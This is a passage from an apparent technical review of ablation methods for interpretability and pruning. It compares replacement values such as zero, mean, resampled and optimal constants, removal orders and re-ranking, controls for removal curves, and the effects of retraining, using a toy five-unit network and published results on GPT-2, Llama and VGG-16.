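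Fixing a unit at its mean can also do more damage than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in image classifiers, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, so they used zero throughout. This is probably because their networks used ReLU, so a unit's output is often exactly zero. If a unit outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, zero matches its output nine times out of ten, while its mean of 1 never does. But Ahmad and colleagues treat every replacement value, including zero, as a dose. By their calculation, zero is a neutral dose only when the unit's activations on a matched true and false statement average to zero.

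### Borrowing a value from another input

Resampling replaces a unit's activation with its activation from a run on a different input. This keeps the unit to values it would really produce, an advantage that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The drawback is that the copied value carries information about the wrong input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. A model that responded sensibly to losing this component's information would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson call the first kind of harm deletion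 and the second spoofing. Spoofing is why resampling does twice as much harm as using the mean in the five-unit network.

Resampling several units requires choosing whether to take all their values from the same input. If h3 and h4 both take their values from one other input, they still cancel and the error stays at 0. If each takes its value from a different input, they often don't cancel, and the error is 0.5.

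Researchers can reduce spoofing by carefully choosing the input that supplies the replacement activation. In the task that Wang and colleagues studied, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A suitable replacement prompt, called a counterfactual, is the same sentence with different names in the same places. Li and Janson point out that many tasks don't allow such closely matched prompts. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so activations copied position by position belong to the wrong words. A counterfactual also shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement activation may still contain useful information about the original.

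### Values the later layers never met

Training fits the later layers to the activations that occur during training. Their response to other activations is largely accidental, so replacing a unit's activation with a value outside its usual range can cause errors that have little to do with losing the unit.

Replacing a unit's activation with its real value from another input can still produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for two units whose joint activations fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the pair at (r, 0), measured from the centre, and another puts it at (0, r). Taking the first value from the first input and the second value from the second input gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and outside the disc. They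 extend the proof to nearly every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The same problem occurs in the five-unit network, where h1 and h2 always agree in normal use but disagree half the time if h1 takes its value from a random input.

Grant and colleagues do not regard all such departures as harmful. Some have no effect on later computation, while others activate normally inactive pathways and can make a wrong explanation look right. Which ones matter depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make. Li and Janson go further, arguing that it often makes little sense to worry about unfamiliar combinations in themselves. The activations in a layer usually determine one another almost completely, so changing any one of them creates a combination new to the model. They focus instead on whether the replacement passes misleading information to later layers. That seems right,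 but it is harder to check than whether an activation is unusual. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem by building test cases with known misleading interventions and scoring detectors against them.

### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces component A with the constant

a\* = argminₐ E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, and M_A(X, a) is its prediction when component A has the value a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, E averages over the inputs, and argmin gives the value of a that minimizes this average. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

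They justify this choice by asking how well the model could have done without the component. "Without" means that the replacement must carry no information about the current input. Zero, the mean and a randomly resampled value all meet this condition, but a counterfactual value does not. "Could" means that the best result among the replacements that meet this condition is the one that counts. If two replacements both remove all the information but one gives a larger error, the extra error can't come from the missing information, so it must come from spoofing.

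Therefore, no information-free replacement can beat the best constant. The average loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from its possible values, which is never lower than the smallest of those losses. When the later computation is linear in the component and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean, as in the five-unit network. In the example with −1 and 1, either value is optimal and the loss from replacement is 0.

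Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense", and the qualification is fair. They show that it answers their question, but someone deciding which units to delete from a working program may have a different question. Li and Janson also accept that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of importance is correct.

They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small's name task by removing each of 156 components in turn. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the blocks of neurons that follow them. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss by 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as using the mean. The theorem guarantees that optimal ablation increases the loss less, so only the size of the difference is informative. Comparing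 each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, which the theorem doesn't cover, gives better evidence. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for resampling and the mean, and 0.590 for zero.

Li and Janson also searched for the best whole circuit under each replacement rule, this time removing connections instead of whole components. For circuits that kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32 per cent lower than counterfactual replacement, 62 per cent lower than mean replacement and 88 per cent lower than resampling.

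Li and Janson also scored the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower. Under the other rules, circuits smaller than the one found by hand had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson reason that the circuit found by hand probably contains the important components, so its relatively high loss under the other rules must come from spoofing. But the same numbers would appear if the fitted constants were compensating for components the circuit leaves out.

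The choice of replacement also affects which layers seem important. In a test of how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Li and Janson hid the subject of each sentence with either random noise or a fitted constant, then restored the original activations in five attention layers at a time. With the constant, restoring the most important five layers recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer, while a stretch of middle layers recovered 1.7 per cent on average. With noise, the corresponding figures were 20.2 and 7.0 per cent, so importance looked more spread out.

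### What a fitted constant can hide

Fitting a constant uses the correct answers, or at least the full model's answers, and it may find a value that makes the rest of the network work differently than before. This can happen in a small network where unit m outputs x1 and unit g outputs 1 or 2, depending on some other input. Unit s computes ReLU(x1 − g), which is always 0 because x1 is at most 1. The network outputs m + s, which therefore always equals m.

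Suppose we keep s and replace m and g with fitted constants. The best constants are both 0, because s then computes ReLU(x1), which equals x1. The error is 0, so s looks sufficient for the task even though it contributes nothing to it in the full network. Setting m and g to zero without fitting happens to give the same false result. Replacing them with their means, 0.5 and 1.5, leaves s at 0 and gives an error of 0.25.

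Li and Janson raise this objection, noting that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use. They reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste computing capacity. This argument is weakest for overparameterised networks, which have capacity to spare. When searching for circuits, they do limit the fit by using one constant for each component, because using one for each connection could add to the model's computing power. Another safeguard would be allowing only values that the unit produces on real inputs. That would rule out setting g to 0, though not every misleading combination of values.

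*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard for pieces of a network's weights. A piece is unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same when the piece is completely or partly removed, alone or together with other unimportant pieces. If this standard were applied to units, g would count as important, because with m in place and x1 equal to 1, halving g from 1 to 0.5 switches s on and raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

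### How far published results move

Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits to see how much such choices matter. Wang and colleagues had described the name-task circuit as a set of connections, but their published score of 87 per cent came from replacing whole attention heads outside the circuit with means, which leaves many other connections intact. When Miller's group replaced the connections instead, the score rose to about 150 per cent, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, but the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads.

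Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and it was higher when the group averaged the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing one average by another. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a respectable average score and still match the model poorly on many prompts.

The second circuit completes documentation for Python code, and using means instead of resampled values raised its connection-level score sharply. The third identifies which of three sports a famous player plays, and switching from means to resampled values cut its accuracy to zero. Replacing everything with means leaves the model at chance accuracy, which is a third, but resampled values push it towards a particular wrong sport. The researchers who found this circuit wanted only to locate where the model recalls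 the fact, so the zero accuracy doesn't contradict their finding.

Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where there should be no dispute about the correct circuit. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with zero breaks the program, but resampling it changes nothing. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to do poorly on these models because they searched with resampled values, or approximations to them, while the circuit treated as correct was defined using zeros. When the group instead compared their results with the circuit defined by resampling, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

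Tests of sufficiency may be especially sensitive. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and tested one set of components per prediction in two ways:

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the set is removed | Prediction survives when only the set is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled value | 75% | 3% |

Setting removed units to zero looks best for sufficiency, but Oskin attributes this to the components outside the set. Most of what the model computes at a given position makes the predicted word less likely, and zeroing everything outside the set removes that effect. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. With all other heads set to zero, a comparison set of heads kept more of the model's accuracy than the proposed circuit did in several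 languages, yet removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit.

A stricter replacement can also make a circuit hard to validate. In early results for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, resampling from the whole training distribution was a much harder test to pass than mean replacement. The paper used means but acknowledged the objection that they remove variation the model may depend on.

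In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared three of the rules by using the same scoring method to find circuits with counterfactual values, means and fitted constants. They then measured the average gap between circuit and model over many circuit sizes. On GPT-2 small's name task the gaps were 0.03, 0.29 and 0.30 respectively. However, they evaluated every circuit with counterfactual values, which they acknowledge favours circuits found the same way. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the scores against the true connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the mean scored 0.78, fitted constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. They fitted the constants before the search instead of during it, which takes less compute than Li and Janson's full method, so the full method might do better.

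Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing certain attention heads returned it to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani's conclusions were also the same with zeros as with means. The replacement did matter in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tested how well removing single heads identifies those that can take over from others in GPT-2 small. The score was 0.603 with zero and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance.

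The practical solution is to repeat the test with more than one replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of attention heads. It compares removing the heads outright with copying their activations between two inputs, in each direction, and reports how much the measured effect depends on the method.

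## Choosing the order of removal and reading the error curve

A removal curve plots a network's error against the number of units removed. One network can give different curves even when the method of scoring importance and the replacement value stay the same, because removing a unit can change the scores of the remaining units.

The simpler of the two usual procedures ignores this. With a fixed ranking, the experimenter scores every unit once, in the intact network, and then removes them in order from the lowest score to the highest. With re-ranking, the experimenter repeats three steps until no units remain:

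1. Score every unit still in the network.
2. Remove the unit with the lowest score.
3. Record the error.

Re-ranking is a greedy procedure, which means that it takes the best single step available each time and never looks further ahead.

### Both procedures on the five-unit network

Replacing one unit's output with zero in the intact five-unit network raises the error by 0 for h5, 0.125 each for h1 and h2, and 0.5 each for h3 and h4. If the experimenter breaks ties by ranking the lower-numbered unit first, the fixed ranking is h5, h1, h2, h3, h4.

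Removing h5 doesn't change the error, and removing h1 raises it to 0.125. Removing h2 next raises the error by 0.375, to 0.5. In the intact network, removing h2 would have raised it by only 0.125, but with h1 gone, h2 is the only source of x1. The two remaining units cancel each other. Removing h3 then leaves a network that outputs −x2, with an error of 1.5, three times the error of a network with no units.

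Re-ranking also removes h5 and h1 first. Removing h2 next would bring the error to 0.5, h3 to 0.875, and h4 to 0.375, so it removes h4. Without h4 the output is 0.5·x1 + x2, and the unwanted x2 partly makes up for the missing half of x1. Re-ranking then removes h3, which lowers the error to 0.125, and finally h2.

The table compares these curves with three others:

| Order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | 5 removed |
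|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking: h5, h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Re-ranking: h5, h1, h4, h3, h2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Cancelling pair early: h5, h3, h4, h1, h2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Highest cost first: h3, h4, h1, h2, h5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 120 possible orders | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

With one unit left, re-ranking gives an error of 0.125, compared with 1.5 for the fixed ranking. But it misses the best pair, which is left after removing h5, h3 and h4 in that order. The error along that order returns to zero with two units left, after peaking at 0.5. A greedy procedure can't find this order, because removing h3 or h4 looks like the worst possible step until both are gone.

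Re-ranking also takes a lot of computation. If experimenters score each unit by measuring how much its removal changes the error, re-ranking n units after every removal takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1, or n(n + 1)/2, passes through the data. That is 15 passes for five units, 5,050 for a hundred, and about 8.9 million for the 4,224 filters of VGG-16. Experimenters can save computation by using a derivative score or by removing several units between scorings.

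### Plateaus, sharp rises and spikes

A flat stretch in the curve means that removing those units did not change the error, given the units already removed. They may have been irrelevant, or the remaining units may have supplied the same information.

Sometimes the error curve is flat because of how the experimenter measures performance. Suppose the five-unit network classifies an input as 1 whenever its output exceeds 0.4. With h5 and h1 removed, its output is still 0.5 whenever x1 is 1, so it gets all four cases right. Removing h2 as well reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, but the squared error starts to rise before that removal. Plotting a continuous error alongside accuracy shows this damage before accuracy drops.

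The jump in error when h2 is removed also illustrates a common cause of sharp rises, the loss of the last copy of something. If h2 had gone first, removing h1 would have caused exactly the same jump, so the whole jump can't be credited to h2.

The error can also rise because one member of a cancelling group was removed, and it then falls again when the rest of the group is removed. The experimenter can't tell the two causes apart when the error rises, so they have to keep removing units. On the re-ranked curve, with a tolerance of 0.15, an experimenter who stops at the first error above the tolerance will report that three units are needed, when running the test to the end would show that one is enough.

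Performance can even rise above its starting level during pruning. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, pruned connections in AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 image categories. Their score for how well a circuit does the job of the original output unit rose at first, and at its peak the median circuit had 13.3 per cent of its connections and scored 188 per cent of the unpruned baseline. They suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. A circuit that scores 188 per cent behaves differently from the full network, so the experimenter should also measure the difference between the circuit's output and the original unit's.

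### What Sharma, Wolfe and Raj found

Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, tried both procedures on networks small enough to measure how removing each unit changed the error. They were following up Mozer and Smolensky's observation that a few hidden units account for most of a network's performance. Their main networks classified handwritten digits, using 5,000 MNIST images shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels. Each network had 100 hidden units, either in one layer or in two layers of 50. The units used the sigmoid function, a smooth curve with outputs between 0 and 1. They ranked the units by the measured change in error, by a slope estimate of that change, and by an estimate that included curvature. They never retrained the networks.

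With a fixed ranking, all three scores failed, and the error began to climb as soon as pruning began. One score was the measured change in error from removing each unit, which involves no approximation, so inaccurate estimates can't explain its failure. Re-ranking by this measure after each removal starts with the same unit as the fixed ranking, so the two curves can differ only from the second removal onwards. The fixed ranking therefore failed because it assumed that the effect of removing each unit would stay the same as other units were removed.

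Re-ranking units by their measured effect on the error worked much better. About 60 per cent of the units could be removed from the one-layer network, and about 40 per cent from the two-layer network, without a major loss of performance, though Sharma and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "major". They attribute the lower figure to stronger dependencies between units in a deeper network. This is plausible, but each layer of the two-layer network was also half as wide as the single layer. On the digits, the curvature estimate did consistently better than the slope, but neither matched the measured effects. On two simpler tasks, which involved deciding whether a point lay inside a given shape, the curvature estimate came very close.

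Sharma and colleagues' most striking curves came from networks trained to compute the cosine of a single input. In a network with two layers of 10 units, the error stayed nearly constant until half the units had been removed. In a network with two layers of 50, the error rose little until 90 per cent had been removed. About ten units remained in both cases, and Sharma and colleagues report that their cosine networks always used 10 or 11, however many they had. If such a network were instead built by hand so that each unit handled a small range of inputs, every unit would be useful and the error would rise steadily as units were removed.

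In the smaller cosine network, the curvature-based order made the error rise sharply after a few bad choices, then return to zero after the sixth removal. Sharma and colleagues explain that the removed units had been cancelling one another in one part of the network. That seems right, because the error can return to zero only if the removed units together contributed almost nothing, even though some of them mattered individually.

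They also write that the larger network leaves its surplus units "to cancel each others influence". The evidence for this is weaker, because irrelevant or redundant units would produce the same long plateau.

Another of their experiments helps distinguish these cases. At intervals during the pruning of the digit networks, they multiplied the output of the next unit to be removed by factors from 0 to 10. For some units, even quadrupling the output had no effect on the error. Scaling a merely redundant unit would usually change the error. In the five-unit network, for example, doubling h1 makes the output too high and raises the error to 0.125, whereas multiplying h5 by any factor leaves the error unchanged. So at least some of the surplus units in the digit networks had no influence at that stage, unless the units they fed were saturated and could not respond.

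### Do low-ranked units have a role to play?

Sharma and colleagues concluded from the failure of the fixed ranking that the apparently irrelevant units "do have a role to play" after training, because the relevant units rely on them. Redundancy is a simpler explanation for the failure. In the five-unit network, the fixed ranking discards h1 and h2 early because removing either one adds little error while the other is present. Units h3 and h4 don't rely on h1 or h2, since they behave the same with or without them.

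The measured increase in error from removing a unit also counts against the idea of hidden support, because it includes any damage to other units that relied on the removed one. If an important unit depended on another unit, removing that other unit alone would raise the error, so it would not be ranked low. When removing a low-ranked unit raises the error only after other units are gone, the more likely reason is that those units had been making the same contribution. The re-ranking results fit this explanation, since 60 of the 100 units in the one-layer network turned out to be dispensable.

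A third possible explanation is the use of zero as the replacement value. A sigmoid unit's output is never negative, so switching it off shifts the total that the next layer receives. If ten units barely vary and each adds 0.05 to the network's output, removing one raises the squared error by 0.05², or 0.0025, so all ten rank low. Removing all ten shifts the output by 0.5 and raises the squared error by 0.25, ten times the sum of the separate increases. Re-ranking can limit the damage by choosing units whose shifts offset one another. Setting removed units to their means would prevent the shifts, so a fixed ranking that failed with zeros but worked with means would point to this explanation. Sharma and colleagues switched the units off, so their curves can't distinguish this explanation from redundancy.

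Their practical advice survives either way: an experimenter who wants a small subnetwork should score the remaining units again after each removal.

### The same comparison in language models

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures by removing much larger pieces of a language model. These were whole blocks from the model's stack, each with its own attention heads and neurons, and each was scored by the accuracy lost without it. After they removed eight of Mistral-7B's 32 blocks, its accuracy on a set of maths problems was 0.22 with a fixed ranking and 0.44 with re-ranking, which led them to remove a different eight.

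Importance scores rose for some blocks and fell for others as pruning proceeded. Block 17 began with moderate importance and became highly important after later blocks were removed, as a redundant unit would. Removing block 23 initially raised accuracy on the maths problems and made block 31 less important. Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that block 31 had been correcting harm done by block 23.

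When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, re-ranking gave higher accuracy on five of eight benchmarks and the fixed ranking on three. The biggest difference was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where re-ranking kept 84.0 per cent accuracy and the fixed ranking 52.2. The fixed ranking's biggest lead was about 3 points. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that the three results favouring the fixed ranking may reflect differences between the questions used for scoring and those used for testing. They also note that finding the best set of blocks is a hard search problem, which a greedy procedure doesn't solve.

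Re-ranking helps only if the score responds to earlier removals. Hinostroza and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, a popular score that takes little compute and measures how little a block changes the direction of the activations that pass through it. These scores barely changed as they removed blocks, so re-ranking made almost no difference. Re-ranking units by the size of their own weights without retraining gives the original order every time, because the remaining weights never change.

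In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) found that removing everything in one step tended to work better for light pruning, while gradual removal with retraining between steps tended to work better for heavy pruning.

### Controls for a removal curve

A long plateau doesn't show that a ranking is good, because a network with many spare units may tolerate almost any order of removal. A random order gives the baseline. In the five-unit network, the fixed ranking beats the random average for the first two removals and is about level with it after three. After four, its error is 1.5, against 0.55 for the random average. The sum of the five errors, a rough measure of the area under each curve, is also higher for the fixed ranking (2.625) than for the random average (2.25).

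Removing the highest-ranked units first is a useful second control. If the ranking is good, this order should do much more damage than the normal one. In the five-unit network it does less, with an area of 1.625, and the error returns to zero after two removals. An experimenter could infer from this that each of the two top-ranked units ranks high only because the other is present.

However, finding a small sufficient set requires the whole error curve, not just the area under it. Re-ranking and the order that removes the cancelling pair early both have an area of 1.125, but only the second reaches zero error with two units.

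In larger networks, a random baseline should average several random orders. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's blocks without retraining. Random removal, averaged over five choices of blocks, left 25.5 per cent accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Re-ranking blocks by the measured drop in performance from removing them left 63.0 per cent.

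Morcos and colleagues used only random-order curves, with ten orders for each network, to test whether networks that memorise their training examples depend on their units differently from networks that learn a general pattern. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the labels in three sets of images. Since a network can't generalise from random labels, they measured accuracy on the training examples. The memorising networks lost accuracy much faster as units were removed. They suggest that memorising takes more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to take out something the network needs.

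Networks trained on correct labels also differed in how well they withstood the removal of units. In a set of 200 networks of the same design, trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate varied. The five that did best on new images were more robust to removal than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the accuracy curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Because two networks with the same design and data can have very different curves, experimenters should repeat the test over several training runs before making a general claim about how many units a task requires.

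The training method can also determine the length of a plateau. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, so that the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All of them lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the fraction used in training. After that, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels. They had predicted this, reasoning that a memorising network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies of what it stores. Such a plateau would reflect the copies that dropout encouraged, but an experimenter could easily mistake it for evidence that the task is simple.

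These curves measure how much a network depends on a typical unit, not how few units could suffice. The five-unit network does badly under random removal even though h1 and h2 alone compute the target perfectly.

It is also unsafe to choose the order by how easily a person can interpret each unit. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarise the study's other main finding, that "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats, are no more important than units with confusing responses. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity for one class and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers.

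The last control is to choose the removal order on one set of examples and measure the error curve on another. Re-ranking picks the lowest of many noisy estimates at every step, so the error measured on the same examples tends to be too low. Hinostroza and colleagues scored blocks on each benchmark's training questions and reported accuracy on its test questions. They found that about 500 examples were enough for stable scores. The examples also have to suit the task. The pruned Llama model averaged 50.2 per cent over the eight benchmarks when they chose blocks using general web text, and 65.0 per cent when they used a mixture of questions from all eight.

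### Removing and scoring units in groups

Some recent methods test groups of units directly instead of relying on a long sequence of single removals. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for the "core" units behind individual categories in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They worked backwards from the output for a category, selecting up to 16 units in the preceding layer for each unit already chosen. They then tested keeping only the core units and switching off only the core units, and compared each result with that for an equal number of random units. Keeping the core units preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. Switching off the core units in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random units there had very little effect.

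The random groups make this stronger evidence than a plateau alone. But Cao and colleagues chose the core units by adding up individual scores. Those sums matched the measured effect of removal well for single units, but less well as the groups grew. A set chosen this way can leave out units that matter only in combination.

*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (Wang, 2026) combines group tests with re-ranking. It compares which units in a layer behave alike before and after the layer's nonlinear function, and gives low scores to units that take little part in the biggest changes. It then removes a few low-scoring units at a time and rescores the rest, with no retraining until the end. To check the score, Wang removed small groups of units from a trained digit classifier. Removing high-scoring groups lowered accuracy by an average of 0.72 percentage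 points more than removing low-scoring groups. The difference was highly statistically significant, but each test removed only a small group from an otherwise intact network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of many removals.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, score joint effects explicitly. They prune "features", which are learned components of a substitute model that imitates a language model and is easier to interpret. Their method first ranks the features by a slope estimate. It then takes those just below the cut-off and tests each one with a sample of eight features from the group it has already selected. The joint effect of features b and c is

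M(b and c together) − M(b alone) − M(c alone)

where M is how much of the model's original behaviour the features recover. A positive result means that the two do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and the method moves such features up the ranking. A negative result suggests redundancy, which the method ignores.

In Llama-3.2-1B, this rescued a feature that responds to words beginning with J. The feature had a positive joint effect with one that detects given names, and a negative joint effect with one specific to "Jacob", which carries much of the same information.

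The overall gains were modest. On the name-completion task, with 50 features per prompt, the share of the original behaviour recovered rose from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features there was no gain. Results varied between prompts by far more than these differences. Choosing features carefully still mattered, because random selection from the active features needed about 4,000 features to match the original model as closely as the basic slope ranking did with 100.

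Chen and his co-authors also show why single removals are a poor guide in such models. Removing one feature often had no effect because others made up for it. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when removed alone. Beyond roughly 200 features, a ranking based on single removals was no better than a random one.

Applying the same formula to the five-unit network reveals a separate weakness in joint scores. Let M be the reduction in error compared with an empty network. For h1 and h2 the joint effect is 0.5 − 0.375 − 0.375 = −0.25, which correctly marks them as redundant. For h3 and h4 it is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1, because h3 cancels the error that h4 adds on its own. A bonus for positive joint effects would therefore favour keeping h3 and h4, although the network computes its target perfectly with both removed.

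## What retraining after removal changes

A removal test without retraining shows which of a network's current units perform its function. With retraining, the test shows whether the smaller network can learn the function starting from the remaining weights, so a set of units that fails without retraining can pass with it.

The five-unit network shows how far apart the answers can be. The table gives the mean squared error when only one unit remains:

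| Unit kept | Weights as trained | Best outgoing weight | Best values for all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 or h2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| h4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

Unit h1 already outputs x1, so doubling its outgoing weight from 0.5 to 1 is enough. Unit h3 outputs x2, and no outgoing weight can turn that into x1. The best weight, 0.5, reduces the error a little, but only because neither input is ever negative. Full retraining can also change h3's incoming weights to make it output x1, so even one unit of the cancelling pair could do the whole task.

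### Mozer and Smolensky's trimming loop

Mozer and Smolensky retrained their networks after every removal:

1. Train the network until every output is within a set margin of its target.
2. Estimate each unit's removal cost from the slope of the error at its gate.
3. Remove the unit with the lowest estimate.
4. Repeat these steps for a number of removals chosen in advance.

They suggested that a large jump in the lowest score might show when to stop, but did not use this.

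In the train problem, a network with seven inputs and one hidden unit learned to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings. Each input stood for a feature of the train. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. The untrimmed network used nearly all seven inputs, because six of them were partly correlated with the answer. Trimming it to two inputs left one of the working pairs in all 100 runs. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, so random removal would succeed only 9.5 per cent of the time. The other trimming procedures tested succeeded in 50 to 90 per cent of runs.

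This is good evidence that the loop finds inputs that are enough for the task. But the untrimmed network relied on almost all its inputs, so the result is not evidence that it followed a two-feature rule.

The other two experiments compared trimmed networks with networks that were small from the start. A multiplexer receives four data bits and two selector bits, and outputs the data bit that the selectors specify. Of the networks trained with four hidden units, 17 per cent failed to learn this within 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Networks that started with eight units and were trimmed to four, one unit at a time, never failed in 100 runs. They were also slightly quicker, taking a median of 45 epochs in total, compared with 52.

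In the random mapping problem, the networks had to memorise 20 random pairs of inputs and outputs. Networks trained with two hidden units failed in 17 per cent of runs, and networks trimmed from six units to two failed in 8.3 per cent. The trimmed networks did better on nine of the ten sets of pairs, but on the other set they failed in 55 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the untrimmed networks.

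Four units are enough for the multiplexer, since most networks that started with four learned it. The spare units made a solution easier to find. Every remaining weight could change after each removal, so the experiment doesn't identify four of the original eight units that were already computing the multiplexer on their own.

Mozer and Smolensky found that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the criterion with no further training. This surprised them, because the conventional view was that a network with too many units would use all of them to memorise its examples. But after each removal, they retrained the network before removing another unit, so a series of harmless removals doesn't show that the original network contained a four-unit subnetwork that already worked.

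### Recovery after random pruning

If retraining can repair almost any damage, then accuracy after retraining can't show that a score picked the right units. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested this on VGG-16, which classified 69 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly before pruning. They removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the filters in each layer, working back from the last layer. After each layer they fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further from its existing weights, for one epoch. At the end they fine-tuned it for 12 more epochs on a tenth of the training images. They compared six scores with random choice. These are the final accuracies, in per cent, for random choice and for the best and worst scores:

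| Filters removed first | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 |
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 |
| Smallest error gradient | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 |

Weight size was the only score that beat random choice at all three pruning levels. When Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned on all the training images, its lead at 50 per cent pruning shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. On ResNet-50, random choice did slightly better than weight size at every level.

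They attribute the recovery to the plasticity of the networks rather than to the quality of the scores. They also measured accuracy just after pruning each layer, before retraining. Removing filters at random did no more damage than removing them by score, except in the first four layers, where removing the filters with the smallest weights did less damage. This comparison is closer to a removal test without retraining, but the network had already adapted to the loss of filters in later layers.

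Choosing what to remove at random doesn't always work so well. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet in several ways. Without retraining, accuracy collapsed at high pruning rates, and full recovery took about 50 epochs of retraining. Random choice worked well when they removed the input channels of filters, but not when they removed single weights or whole filters. Their best pruned network, with 60 per cent of its parameters removed, reached 72.3 per cent accuracy after retraining, better than the original. But the original network reached 72.1 per cent when they trained it for another 50 epochs, so most of the apparent benefit of pruning came from the extra training.

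The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) treats random pruning as a control for judging other methods. That control is essential when the pruned network is retrained, as Asiaee's results with an image classifier also showed.

### Training the small network from scratch

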